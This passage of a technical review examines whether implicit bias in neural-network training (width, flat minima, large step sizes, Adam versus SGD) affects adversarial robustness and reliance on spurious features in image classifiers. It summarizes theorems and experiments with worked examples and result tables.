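| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At the same λ, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. When Wu and colleagues tuned λ for each width, the widest network had the highest robust accuracy, 8.4 points above the narrowest. But its clean accuracy was also 8.4 points higher, and its stability was almost the same. Most of the benefit of width therefore came from classifying more unperturbed images correctly. Among those correctly classified images, the share still classified correctly under attack rose only from about 65% to 69%.

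These results count somewhat against the idea that wider networks get more robustness from implicit regularization. The best λ doubled from the narrowest network to the widest, whereas one might expect wider networks to need less explicit regularization if the idea were right. The experiment isn't a direct test, because adversarial training may hide or change what SGD would do on its own.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how steeply the loss rises near each image and found that it generally rose more steeply in wider networks. With 100 times as many parameters, the lower bound in the law of robustness would fall by a factor of ten. The measured steepness can increase while the bound falls because training need not find the smoothest function available.

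The team trained networks of all three widths on the same 50,000 images for the same number of epochs, but the widest took about 32 hours of GPU time per run, compared with 12 for the narrowest. In a separate comparison under a stronger set of attacks, the team reached 54.73% robust accuracy at width 10. Adding unlabelled images and using a slightly shallower network of the same width raised this to 60.02%, and doubling the width then raised it to 61.84%. The extra data seem to have helped more than the extra width, and if the team had changed both at once, readers could easily have credited the larger model with the gain.

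### Width, depth and initialization

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied a property closer to the noise tests in the pruning study. They asked how much a network's output changes, on average, when an input moves a short distance in a random direction. Their main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks under "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. With He initialization, a common choice of starting weights, the average change per unit of distance is at most of the order of

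√(h³m/d) · exp(−m/h³) + √(k/d)

where h is the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and k the number of outputs. For five layers, 784 inputs and ten outputs, this is about 1.3 at a width of 10, 2.0 at a width of 62 and 0.12 at a width of 1,000. Greater width first makes the guarantee worse, then better, and finally stops mattering.

The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. Extra layers raise the limit under He initialization. LeCun initialization uses smaller weights, and each extra layer multiplies the limit by about 0.71, so adding five layers to a very wide network cuts it to about 18% of its previous value. But these smaller weights also shrink the network's outputs at the start of training. If the differences between class scores also shrink, a smaller change can still switch the predicted class.

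Wu and colleagues derived an upper limit on sensitivity that grows with the square root of width. This doesn't contradict the result from Zhu and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues bounded the steepest slope near an image, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over random directions. Both results are upper limits, so neither proves that a network's actual sensitivity rises or falls with width.

### When larger models rely more on spurious features

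Extra parameters can clearly make a network less robust to spurious features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with two image tasks in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model had to decide whether a person had blond hair. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature was the background. To stop the common groups from dominating, the team weighted each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group.

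On CelebA, a ResNet10 was trained at widths from 1 to 96. In its worst group, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images. The widest networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model with 90 random features had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. In both tasks, average test error fell as the models grew, so choosing a model by average test accuracy would have favoured the larger ones.

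Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. In their synthetic data, a nearly noiseless spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorize the other 300. The features that determine the label were so noisy that even the best rule based on them gets about 16% of examples wrong, so a model that relies on them has to memorize more, about 480. A small model can't memorize the 300 exceptions, and because the weighting heavily penalizes errors on them, it has to use the noisier features.

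Larger models did better on the worst group when the spurious feature matched the label only half the time, and also when the team replaced the feature with noise. So increasing model size can help or hurt, depending on the data. The third and fourth premises of the pruning argument are that a larger network has a stronger bias and that this bias favours robustness, but in this experiment the larger models' bias favoured the fragile feature.

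Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the loss was reweighted. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on that group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ordinary training and proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, using the spurious feature can lower the test loss, so a model that generalizes better in the usual sense may rely on it more.

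## Does gradient descent favour networks that resist adversarial examples?

The fourth premise of the pruning argument is that the preference that helps networks generalize also makes them robust. Theorists have found mixed evidence for this in the case of adversarial examples. Flat minima limit how fast a network's output changes around its training examples. But in some settings, gradient descent provably reaches a network that generalizes well and is easy to attack.

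### From flat minima to input sensitivity

Sharpness describes what happens when the parameters move, whereas an attacker moves the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two through the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. The rest of the network depends on x only through the product Wx. Write g for the gradient of the output f with respect to Wx. By the chain rule:

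- The gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, and its norm is ‖g‖ · ‖x‖.
- The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, and its norm is at most ‖W‖ · ‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector.

Combining them gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

If small changes to the first-layer weights barely affect the output, then small changes to the input can't affect it much either, unless those weights are large or the input is small.

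As in the analysis of label noise, the sum of the loss's curvatures at an exact fit equals the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples, if the loss is half the squared error and the gradient covers all the parameters. It follows that

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · (sum of curvatures)

So a flat minimum limits the average squared slope at the training inputs, provided that W stays bounded. The product model shows why this condition matters. If it predicts uvx and is fitted to the single example x = 1 with label 1, its slope is 1 at every exact fit. At (u, v) = (1, 1), the inequality limits the squared slope to 2, which is close to the true value of 1. At (4, 0.25), the larger first weight raises the limit to about 257, which is too loose to be useful.

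Ma and Ying argue that training rarely makes the first layer large on its own, because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps, then only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

They also measured both kinds of gradient in this network and in a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10. Solutions with small parameter gradients also had small input gradients, and SGD tended to reach them with large step sizes or small batches. This is the most direct evidence so far that the noise in SGD can make a network less sensitive to its inputs. However, they measured gradients at the training images, not how often an attack succeeds.

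### What the link needs for new inputs

An attacker usually targets new images, so the limit has to hold away from the training examples too. Ma and Ying need two further conditions for this.

The first is that the parameter gradients don't grow much when the parameters move a short distance from the solution. This helps because a change in the weights can have the same effect as a change in the input. If the input x moves to x + Δ, some matrix W′ slightly different from the weight matrix W satisfies W′x = W(x + Δ), so the network would give the same output if x stayed fixed and W changed to W′.

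The second condition is that almost every new input lies close to a training input. This is plausible only if the data lie near a surface with few dimensions. Ten points are enough to come within 0.05 of every position on a line of length 1, but doing the same in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes more than ten billion.

Under these conditions, Ma and Ying derive upper bounds on the test error and on the effect of small attacks on the training examples, but the bounds are very loose. They follow from the requirement that SGD be stable at the solution. In its simplest form, this requirement keeps the sum of curvatures below 2p/η for a network with p parameters and step size η. With a million parameters, 50,000 training examples and a step size of 0.1, the corresponding bound allows the output to change by about 1.4 million times the distance the input moves, before including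 the other factors. Stricter forms of stability give lower bounds, which also fall as batches get smaller.

The simplest upper bound grows with p, so it doesn't support the idea that extra parameters strengthen the effect. It also doesn't show that larger networks are more sensitive, because it is only an upper bound.

### A wide margin in the wrong space

In networks with more than one layer, gradient descent tends to widen the normalized margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that widening this margin can bring the decision boundary closer to the inputs.

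An example adapted from theirs shows how. Suppose each input has 100 features and belongs to one of 100 tight clusters. At the centre of cluster j, feature j equals 10 and the other features equal 0. Fifty clusters have the label +1 and the other fifty have the label −1. Here are three two-layer ReLU networks that give every centre a score of exactly 1 or −1, matching its label:

- The threshold network has one hidden unit per cluster, which computes max(0, 0.2xⱼ − 1). The unit stays at zero until feature j exceeds 5.
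- The no-threshold network also has one unit per cluster, but the unit computes max(0, 0.1xⱼ).
- The averaging network has one unit per class, which adds up the 50 features of that class, multiplies the sum by 0.1 and sets negative results to zero.

In all three, units for positive clusters raise the score and units for negative clusters lower it. The table gives the size of the parameters after rescaling each unit to make them as small as possible. This rescaling doesn't change the outputs.

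| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Normalized margin | Smallest change that brings a centre's score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 204 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| No threshold | 20 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Averaging | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The averaging network has by far the widest normalized margin and is the easiest to attack. An attacker who starts from the centre of a positive cluster can lower each of the 50 positive features by 0.1 and raise each of the 50 negative features by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it from 1 to 0 while moving the input a distance of only 0.1 × √100 = 1. In the threshold network, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.02, because 99 of the 100 units remain at zero. The thresholds provide this protection but require large bias terms, which reduce the normalized margin.

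Flatness doesn't reliably separate these networks either. If the inputs vary slightly around the centres, the flattest rescaled copy of the threshold network has a sum of curvatures of about 20, compared with about 25 for the averaging network. The averaging network is only slightly sharper, yet a change one fifth as large can fool it. This doesn't contradict Ma and Ying's inequality, because the norm of the averaging network's first-layer matrix is about four times that of the threshold network's.

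Random noise is much less harmful than the attack. Noise of length 1 typically changes the averaging network's score by only about 0.1, because most of its effects cancel. Even noise five times as long causes an error only about 2% of the time. A network can therefore be vulnerable to attack but still perform fairly well under the kind of noise used to test corruption robustness.

### Theorems on clustered data

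Vardi and colleagues proved that, at least on certain data, the conflict affects which network training produces. Their inputs have d features and length √d, and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A two-layer ReLU network with one unit per example can classify all of them correctly and withstand changes of length proportional to √d, which is the best possible rate. But by Lyu and Li's theorem, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues showed that at every KKT point, a change of length on the order of √(d/m) flips the prediction on any of the m examples, provided both classes are well represented among them.

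The attack is also simple. The attacker adds the training inputs labelled +1, subtracts those labelled −1, and moves each input along or against the resulting direction, depending on its label. The same direction works for every training example and for every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width or starting weights. This matches the well-known observations that one perturbation can fool a real network on many images and that an attack designed for one network often works on others.

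*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, each with a single label. The paper proves that, with about k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster, every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly with high probability. Training therefore doesn't overfit harmfully, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. However, if each class has a similar number of clusters, changing the inputs by an amount of order √(d/k) flips almost all of these correct predictions. Here too, a robust network exists that can withstand changes of up to √d/8.

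The same bias therefore gives good generalization and poor adversarial robustness. The trained network behaves much like a linear classifier that responds to all k cluster directions at once, as the averaging network does. The data are separated well enough to allow a more robust classifier. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example generalizes equally well and withstands input changes of size proportional to √d.

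In these results, training misses the robust solution at every width, even though the law of robustness doesn't rule out a smooth fit in a wide enough network. Vardi and colleagues tested widths from 100 to 8,000 on random inputs with random labels, and found that width made almost no difference to the size of the attack needed to fool the network.

### How far the theorems reach

The assumptions exclude most practical cases. Both theorems assume a two-layer ReLU network, two classes, and gradient flow that runs until the direction of the weights converges. They don't cover convolutional layers, shortcut connections or weight decay.

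The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues also restricts the data. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values), it allows at most 1,024 training examples, even if they are exactly perpendicular. A second version allows any number of examples but restricts those with the smallest margin. In simulations with up to d^1.5 random examples, well beyond what the main theorem allows, at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and the same small perturbation changed the prediction on all of these.

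Frei and colleagues allow much larger training sets but few clusters. With 3,072 input values and perpendicular centres, their assumptions permit at most nine clusters, even if a typical input is only a distance of about 1 from its centre. The theorem is most informative when the number of input values, d, and the number of clusters, k, both grow, because the gap between the robust network and the trained one grows with √k. With only a few clusters, the theorem need not imply any serious weakness.

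The lack of sampling noise in gradient flow also matters. Because the theorems cover every KKT point, noise could help only by keeping training away from such points altogether or by changing the network during the long period before it gets close to one.

### Why training averages features

Li and colleagues studied ordinary gradient descent over a limited number of steps, in a similar setting with perpendicular cluster centres. They proved that each hidden unit's weights approach a nearly equally weighted sum of all the cluster centres in its class, which they call feature averaging. Within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly but fails on nearly all of them under an attack of order √(d/k).

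This result shows that the weakness can appear without unrealistically long training. But the proof assumes small initial weights and a fixed second layer. Ignoring constants, it also requires k¹⁰ input features and k⁷ examples for k clusters, or ten billion features and ten million examples for just ten clusters. The averaging still appeared in a simulation with ten clusters but only 3,072 features and 1,000 examples.

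The two-class task doesn't reward a network for telling apart clusters with the same label. Li and colleagues therefore tried training on finer labels that identify the cluster. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster's direction, and that combining the cluster probabilities into a two-class prediction gives robustness proportional to √d. In the example with 100 clusters, once the weights are large enough, an attacker needs a change of about 7 to make a feature from a negative cluster overtake the true one.

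Finer labels alone don't guarantee adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that predicts the clusters correctly but is fragile because it still mixes features from the same class. Gradient descent avoids that solution in their setting. Its implicit bias favours robustness with finer labels but works against it with two labels.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks on two-class versions of MNIST (odd and even digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes). Networks trained on all ten labels resisted attacks better than those trained on two, even though the attacks targeted the same two-class decision. The extra labels could help in other ways, so this doesn't prove that averaging caused the difference. They found more direct evidence by retraining only the last two layers of a pre-trained ResNet18. Each unit's weights aligned about equally with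 all five classes in its group when the layers were retrained with two labels, but mainly with one class when they were retrained with ten.

### A different activation function can reverse the bias

The activation function also matters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with what they call a polynomial ReLU. For an input of length 1, it multiplies a unit's usual output by cos(α)^(p − 1), where α is the angle between the input and the unit's weights, and p is a chosen constant (not the number of parameters). Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a larger p makes units respond less to inputs that point in a different direction from their weights.

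This changes how units turn early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the units mostly change direction before they grow. Each positive unit turns towards a sum of the positive centres that activate it, each weighted in proportion to cos(α)^(p − 1).

Suppose a unit points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), between two perpendicular centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With p = 1, both centres have equal weight, so the unit turns towards (1, 1), the direction of their average. With p = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so the weighted sum points in the unit's current direction and the unit doesn't turn. With p = 3, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, which favour the closer centre more strongly, so the unit turns towards (1, 0) and ends up representing one cluster. This explains why Min and Vidal need an exponent of at least 3.

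When the data form k clusters with centres of length 1, a network that averages the clusters withstands adversarial changes to the input of length up to about 1/√k. For a network that represents each cluster separately, the limit is about 0.71, which is about seven times as large when there are 100 clusters. Both networks classify unaltered inputs well, so test accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them.

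Min and Vidal proved these properties for the two ideal solutions but only conjectured that training reaches them. In simulations with ten clusters, SGD with batches of 100 learned the class averages when p was 1 and the individual clusters when p was 3. In a 2025 follow-up, Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the polynomial activation on clustered data, as cited in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

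On MNIST, networks trained to separate odd from even digits resisted attacks better as the activation's exponent p increased, and they were slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but their units did not learn individual digits. Larger exponents also helped networks trained to classify all ten digits, where the labels already identify each digit. Increasing the exponent is therefore useful beyond the setting of the theory, but the theory doesn't fully explain why.

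### Robustness can improve very slowly

Even when gradient descent heads towards the most robust solution, it may take an extremely long time to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with one input and two ReLU units, trained on two examples at −1 and 1, labelled −1 and 1 respectively. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. They proved that once the network classifies both examples correctly with a low enough loss, the boundary converges to 0 under gradient descent. For almost all starting weights, however, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

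The boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the w's are the weights and the b's are the biases. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values, while the denominator grows only logarithmically. With starting weights of 2.8 and −0.2, both biases at zero and a step size of 0.05, the boundary starts at 0 but moves away because the units learn at different rates. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example falls from 1 to about 0.79 in the first 500 steps. It then recovers to 0.85 by step 20,000 and reaches 0.92 only after 20 million steps.

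How serious this is depends on how close to the optimum the network needs to be. In this example, the network never falls much more than a fifth short of the best possible distance, but getting within 1% of it would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that larger networks are unlikely to escape the slowdown, since they can contain the same small system. Their theorem assumes a constant step size, and methods that enlarge the step as the loss falls can converge faster in linear models.

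### Adversarial training has its own implicit bias

Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss. At each step, it searches for changes to the training examples that increase the loss, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. This is explicit regularization, but many parameter settings may fit the altered examples, so the optimizer's implicit bias still influences which one training reaches.

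Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied linear classifiers under attacks that can change each feature by up to c. The worst such attack lowers every example's score by c times the sum of the absolute weights. They proved that if some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training example, full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the widest margin after the attack. Earlier proofs required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

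One of their datasets has two examples with the label +1, at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier has no bias term. Ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), which has the widest Euclidean margin. An attacker can then bring the first example's score to zero by changing each feature by about 0.42. Adversarial training that allows changes of up to c = 0.25 per feature converges to (1, 0), which ignores the second feature and raises the change needed to 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this solution because its implicit bias is towards maximizing Euclidean distance, not the change needed per feature, and larger steps don't alter that bias.

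Convergence on this dataset is again slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks as (ln ln t)/ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the loss fluctuate at first, but it eventually falls steadily, and training can be faster overall. For adversarial training, by contrast, Feng and Paudice proved that for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the loss remains well above its minimum, and that the loss can keep rising from time to time forever.

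When neural networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent on ordinary data, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, the stability limit for learning rate η, and stays near it. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first but then fell well below this limit, across different architectures and datasets. This fits the association between flat minima and low input sensitivity, but training on adversarial examples had already pushed the network towards robustness, so the result doesn't show that flatness alone would have made it robust.

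### How much of the premise survives

There is good reason to think that implicit bias affects adversarial robustness, but not that it generally improves it. Ma and Ying's inequality gives the best support for a benefit from SGD in particular, because noise and large steps favour flatter minima. The benefit is a lower slope near the training data, and it depends on the size of the first layer and on how well the training data cover the new inputs. A lower slope doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is far away.

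A preference for solutions that generalize is not always a preference for robust ones. In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the same solutions have both low test error and poor robustness. Extra width doesn't fix this, but finer labels or a different activation function can. Small-batch noise doesn't seem to be a reliable fix either, since Min and Vidal's ReLU networks still averaged their features when trained with SGD. None of these studies compared the adversarial robustness of networks trained with small batches and full batches at equal clean accuracy, so noise could still have a smaller benefit.

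## How do step size and optimizer affect reliance on spurious features?

A network that generalizes well can fail when conditions change, even without an attacker. If the training data contain an easy cue and a harder but more reliable one, the network often learns to rely on the easy cue and fails when that cue stops matching the label. Step size and optimizer both affect which solution training reaches, so varying them is a direct way to test whether implicit bias affects robustness.

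### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They rank features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of each feature alone.

Suppose each example has two features, and the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The first feature, x₁, always equals the label. The second, x₂, is 0 when the label is −1, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability when the label is +1. Both features predict the label perfectly. Classifying by x₁ requires one threshold, at 0, but classifying by x₂ requires two, at −0.5 and 0.5, because the negative examples lie between two groups of positive ones.

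When training data are scarce, preferring the simpler feature, x₁, raises average test accuracy. If the training set has only two positive examples, half the time they have the same value of x₂, say 1. A classifier based on x₂ might then use a single threshold at 0.5 and misclassify every new example with x₂ = −1, a quarter of all examples. A classifier based on x₁ does not make these errors.

Suppose conditions change and x₁ matches the label only half the time. The classifier based on x₁ drops to 50% accuracy, while one that has learned both thresholds for x₂ still gets everything right. With plenty of training data, both classifiers would have scored perfectly on ordinary test images, so no one could tell from those scores which one would fail.

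Shah and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained on data like these, with irrelevant noise features added, puts more weight on x₁ than on x₂. With d features in total, the weights on x₁ are larger by a factor of roughly √d. Each batch in the proof contains a fixed fraction of the training set, so this result doesn't depend on small batches.

Networks showed the same preference on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired 1 with a truck. When the digits were shuffled among the test images, four standard networks, including ResNet50, did little or no better than guessing. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, even though GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. The networks were also easy to attack through the digit. A small perturbation that fooled DenseNet121 put 99.3%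 of its change into that half of the image.

Simplicity bias can even lower ordinary test accuracy. In another dataset, the simplest feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of many complex features predicted all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of test examples wrong. When that feature was removed, they learned the complex ones and made no errors. Tuning the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't solve the problem.

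*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is harder for the network to learn than another.

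### Larger steps reduce the reliance

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the step size on datasets with a known spurious feature. They trained most networks using SGD with a constant step size and no penalty on the weights until training accuracy reached 100%. These networks fit even the training examples that contradict the spurious feature, so differences between them reflect which of the possible fits training reached.

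The datasets ranged from artificial to natural:

- In the parity task, the label depends on whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A shorter string gives the same answer in 90% of training examples.
- In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour matches its class in 97.5% of training images.
- In Double MNIST, the network must name the left digit, but a brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of training images.
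- MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of the joined images, in which the digit matches the photograph 90% of the time.
- In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of corruption usually matches the object.
- CelebA and Waterbirds are the natural datasets from the earlier experiments on model size.

The table shows the lowest and highest values in each range of step sizes. Accuracy is measured on test data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, except for CelebA, where it is measured on the worst group. Prunability is the share of that accuracy that remains after removing whole neurons or filters, averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 90%. Unlike prune potential, it involves no retraining.

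| Dataset | Network | Step sizes | Accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% to 85.7% | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% to 76.1% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% to 86.4% | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% | 0.23 to 0.50 |
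| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% | 0.31 to 0.74 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% to 47.8% | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% to 48.2% | 0.34 to 0.61 |

Accuracy and prunability both generally rose with step size, though their lowest and highest values need not fall exactly at the smallest and largest steps. The gains were often large, but even the best MNIST-CIFAR network got more than half the test images wrong. The CelebA result is weaker evidence. The Swin Transformer started from pre-trained weights, used a variant of Adam and didn't follow the 100% rule, so the smallest steps may have trained it too little. Its best worst-group accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

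Barsbey and colleagues suggest that step size matters more in more expressive networks. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy across step sizes was 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. But the gap was only 24 points for a larger Wide ResNet, and on MNIST-CIFAR and Corrupted CIFAR-10 it was wider for ResNet18 than for ResNet50. The ranges of step sizes also differed, so these results don't establish a trend with parameter count.

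Settings other than step size also help. In a separate comparison using ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the best accuracy was 92.2% from varying the step size, 91.2% from varying momentum and 90.3% from varying the batch size. An explicit penalty on the squared weights reached 89.7%, and combining it with large steps reached 94.3%. Large steps stood out more for improving accuracy and prunability together than for improving accuracy alone.

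That comparison also included a method designed to find flat minima. It reached 91.0% on Colored MNIST but only 34.1% on MNIST-CIFAR, compared with 47.5% for large steps. So although large steps tend to lead to flatter minima, flatness alone is unlikely to explain their benefit.

The team also looked for the effect in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have no labelled spurious feature. They estimated how much each pixel influenced a prediction and found that networks trained with larger steps generalized better and relied less on the background. This suggests that large steps help in ordinary image classification partly by reducing reliance on hidden spurious features. But this evidence is correlational, and a network might use the background less because it has learned the objects better for some other reason.

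### Why confident mistakes could help

In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, a network early in training has learned the spurious feature but not yet the harder one, so it classifies most examples correctly but gets those that contradict the spurious feature wrong. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which makes the network more confident in all its predictions, including the mistakes. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the contradicting examples come to dominate the gradient.

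Suppose a two-class batch has 100 images, 10 of which contradict the spurious feature, and the correct class is ahead by a score of 1 on the other 90 and behind by 1 on these 10. The loss is about 0.31 on each correctly classified image and 1.31 on each misclassified one, so the 10 mistakes account for 32% of the total loss. If the weights grow until all the scores are five times as large, the losses become 0.007 and 5.01, and the mistakes account for 99%.

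The next updates push the network strongly away from the spurious feature. With small steps, this push is weaker, and the network can keep using the feature while it memorizes the exceptions.

Several observations fit this account. Across step sizes, accuracy on the unbiased test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the batch loss that came from contradicting examples during training. In a ResNet18 trained on Colored MNIST with a step size of 0.1, most units that responded mainly to the digit's class after about ten updates still did so at the end, but units that responded mainly to colour often changed. On CIFAR-10, using a large step size for only about the first 1,000 updates gave almost all of its benefit, which suggests that the early part of training matters most.

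This evidence is mostly correlational. A stronger test would be to hold the scores down when training with large steps, or scale them up when training with small ones, and measure whether robustness changes. The closest experiment used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. It raised accuracy to 91.8% on Colored MNIST, almost as much as large steps did, but only to 40.4% on MNIST-CIFAR. Shifting weight to difficult examples can therefore help, but it may not explain the whole effect of large steps.

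The supplement also includes a proof that the gradient falls mainly on the part of the network that uses the spurious feature. The proof assumes that the part using the reliable feature has already stopped changing on the relevant scores, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The team acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete.

The mechanism requires training examples that contradict the spurious feature, and Shah and colleagues' original joined images had none. Their dataset with a 95% predictive feature did have some, but tuning the step size didn't help there, possibly because those examples all lay close to the simple feature's threshold, so the network's mistakes on them would not have been very confident. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a contradicting digit has a fully misleading colour.

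### Adam and SGD under shift

Changing the optimizer also changes the bias. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that sign descent can learn a bent boundary where gradient flow learns a straight one, then ran experiments on Adam and SGD. They call the features that Adam learns "richer" because the network uses more of the available cues.

In one experiment, training images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, while those of 1 and 2 had a green one. When the colours were swapped in the test images, the network trained with Adam classified 86% of them correctly, compared with 66.6% for SGD. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam, as one would expect if the SGD network had learned a simpler rule.

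The next table gives worst-group accuracy on five other datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how one sentence relates to another, and words such as "not" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. This version of MNIST-CIFAR has two classes, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time.

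| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, average accuracy was also almost 11 points lower with SGD, so SGD may just have trained the model badly. MultiNLI is better evidence, because average accuracy was less than two points lower with SGD, while worst-group accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

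On MNIST-CIFAR, retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Despite the low original scores, the earlier layers already contained much of the useful information about the vehicles, but the original last layer made little use of it.

Step size may account for part of Adam's advantage. On MNIST-CIFAR, Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD with a step size of 0.001, the smallest that Barsbey and colleagues tried with ResNet18 on their version of the task. A larger step might have narrowed the gap with Adam. The fairest comparison is on an artificial task with 50 binary features, where Vasudeva and colleagues chose the best of several step sizes for each optimizer. Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and SGD 89.6%, but the gap shrank with a different, commonly used range of starting weights, where Adam reached 97.3% and SGD 95.6%.

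Batch noise didn't make Adam's features richer on the synthetic clusters, where Adam learned a straighter boundary with batches of 50 than with the full batch. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite evidence that SGD reaches flatter minima than Adam, and evidence that flatness may not predict performance under distribution shift, or may even go with worse performance.

### Why the ranking depends on the shift

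Other comparisons don't consistently favour Adam. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) analyses a constructed problem in which SGD's solution resists attacks better than that of adaptive methods, which include Adam. This holds whether the attack is limited in how far it can move the input overall or in how much it can change each feature.

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023), Ma and colleagues found that the two kinds of optimizer differed relatively little in ordinary test accuracy but more in robustness. According to Vasudeva and colleagues' summary of the work, Adam can be more or less robust than gradient descent, depending on whether the noise affects an image's low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness) or high frequencies (fine details such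 as edges and texture).

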